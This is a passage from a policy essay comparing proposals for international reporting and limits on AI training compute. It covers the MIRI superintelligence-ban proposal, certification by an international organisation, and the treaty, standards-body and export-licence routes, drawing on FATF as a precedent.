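The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets no compute threshold. Proposals for international compute reporting come mostly from researchers and differ greatly in how restrictive they are.

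*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025, is among the strictest proposals. It calls for a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. States would have to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and open it to monitoring.

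At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and five years to perform 10^24. The smaller run would cost about $14,000 at two dollars per chip-hour, so monitoring would extend to university laboratories and small start-ups. Covenant-72B, which its developers trained over ordinary internet connections, would fall within the monitored range. An office receiving reports at this level would need automated checks and a large staff.

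The thresholds are this low mainly because developers keep learning to do more with less compute. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training methods. That is logical, but governments would have to police what scientists study and publish, which is much more intrusive than counting chips. A government would find this very hard to justify unless it already believed, as Scher and colleagues do, that superintelligence could kill everyone.

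*International Governance of Civilian AI*, by Trager and colleagues (2023), comes closer to FATF's method. It proposes an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. A country would pass if its laws met the common standard and it enforced them. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified ones, and could restrict exports of AI chips to them. The commercial benefits of membership would give states a reason to join even if they cared little about AI safety.

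This could work well for a medium-sized country that needs foreign chips. It would be less effective against China, which makes its own chips and is too large a trading partner for most countries to shut out. FATF has a similar difficulty with powerful states. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but has not put Russia on its blacklist.

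### Three ways to make the duty international

| | New treaty | Standards body | One state's export licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the precedent | About three and a half years from first talks to entry into force | Seven weeks from September 11 to new recommendations | Three days from the release of the November 2026 rule to its taking effect |
| Who must comply | States that ratify | Nobody, until national law requires it | Anyone who wants the controlled chips |
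| Main form of pressure | Arbitration or a court case, unless a state opts out | Evaluation by other countries and public listing | Loss of supply |
| Coverage of the leading state's own developers | Yes, if it joins | Yes, if it adopts the standard | No |
| Main weakness | The most important states may stay out | Powerful states can resist pressure | Other states have no say and may buy elsewhere |

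Export licences are the only route already in use. They are quick because one government can act alone, but that government can change its mind just as quickly, as the United States did with the AI Diffusion Rule. The information also goes only to the US government. The French or Indian government couldn't use American licence files to find out who was training the largest models, and the files wouldn't include American developers training at home anyway.

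A treaty could put the same duties on American and Chinese developers, which the other two routes would struggle to do. But both governments would have to want it, and the Convention's history suggests that even a widely supported treaty can go almost unratified until there is a crisis. It would also be hard to include Taiwan, which makes most of the world's leading AI chips but is not a UN member. China would almost certainly oppose Taiwan's joining a UN treaty.

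A standards body is the most practical place to start because it could include Taiwan, which already belongs to FATF's partner organisation for the Asia-Pacific region under the name Chinese Taipei. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and the European Union could put the same clause into their laws and evaluate one another's enforcement. They could then offer easier access to chips to any country that passed an evaluation. This would give a data-centre operator in Malaysia or Brazil a commercial reason to want its government to join.

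The group would still know little about training runs inside China. FATF is a somewhat encouraging precedent, because both China and the United States are members and have let foreign experts evaluate how they supervise their banks. Letting foreign experts evaluate how they supervise AI data centres would be a much bigger concession. China would be unlikely to make it while the group's members were restricting its access to chips, so they might have to offer to ease some restrictions in return.
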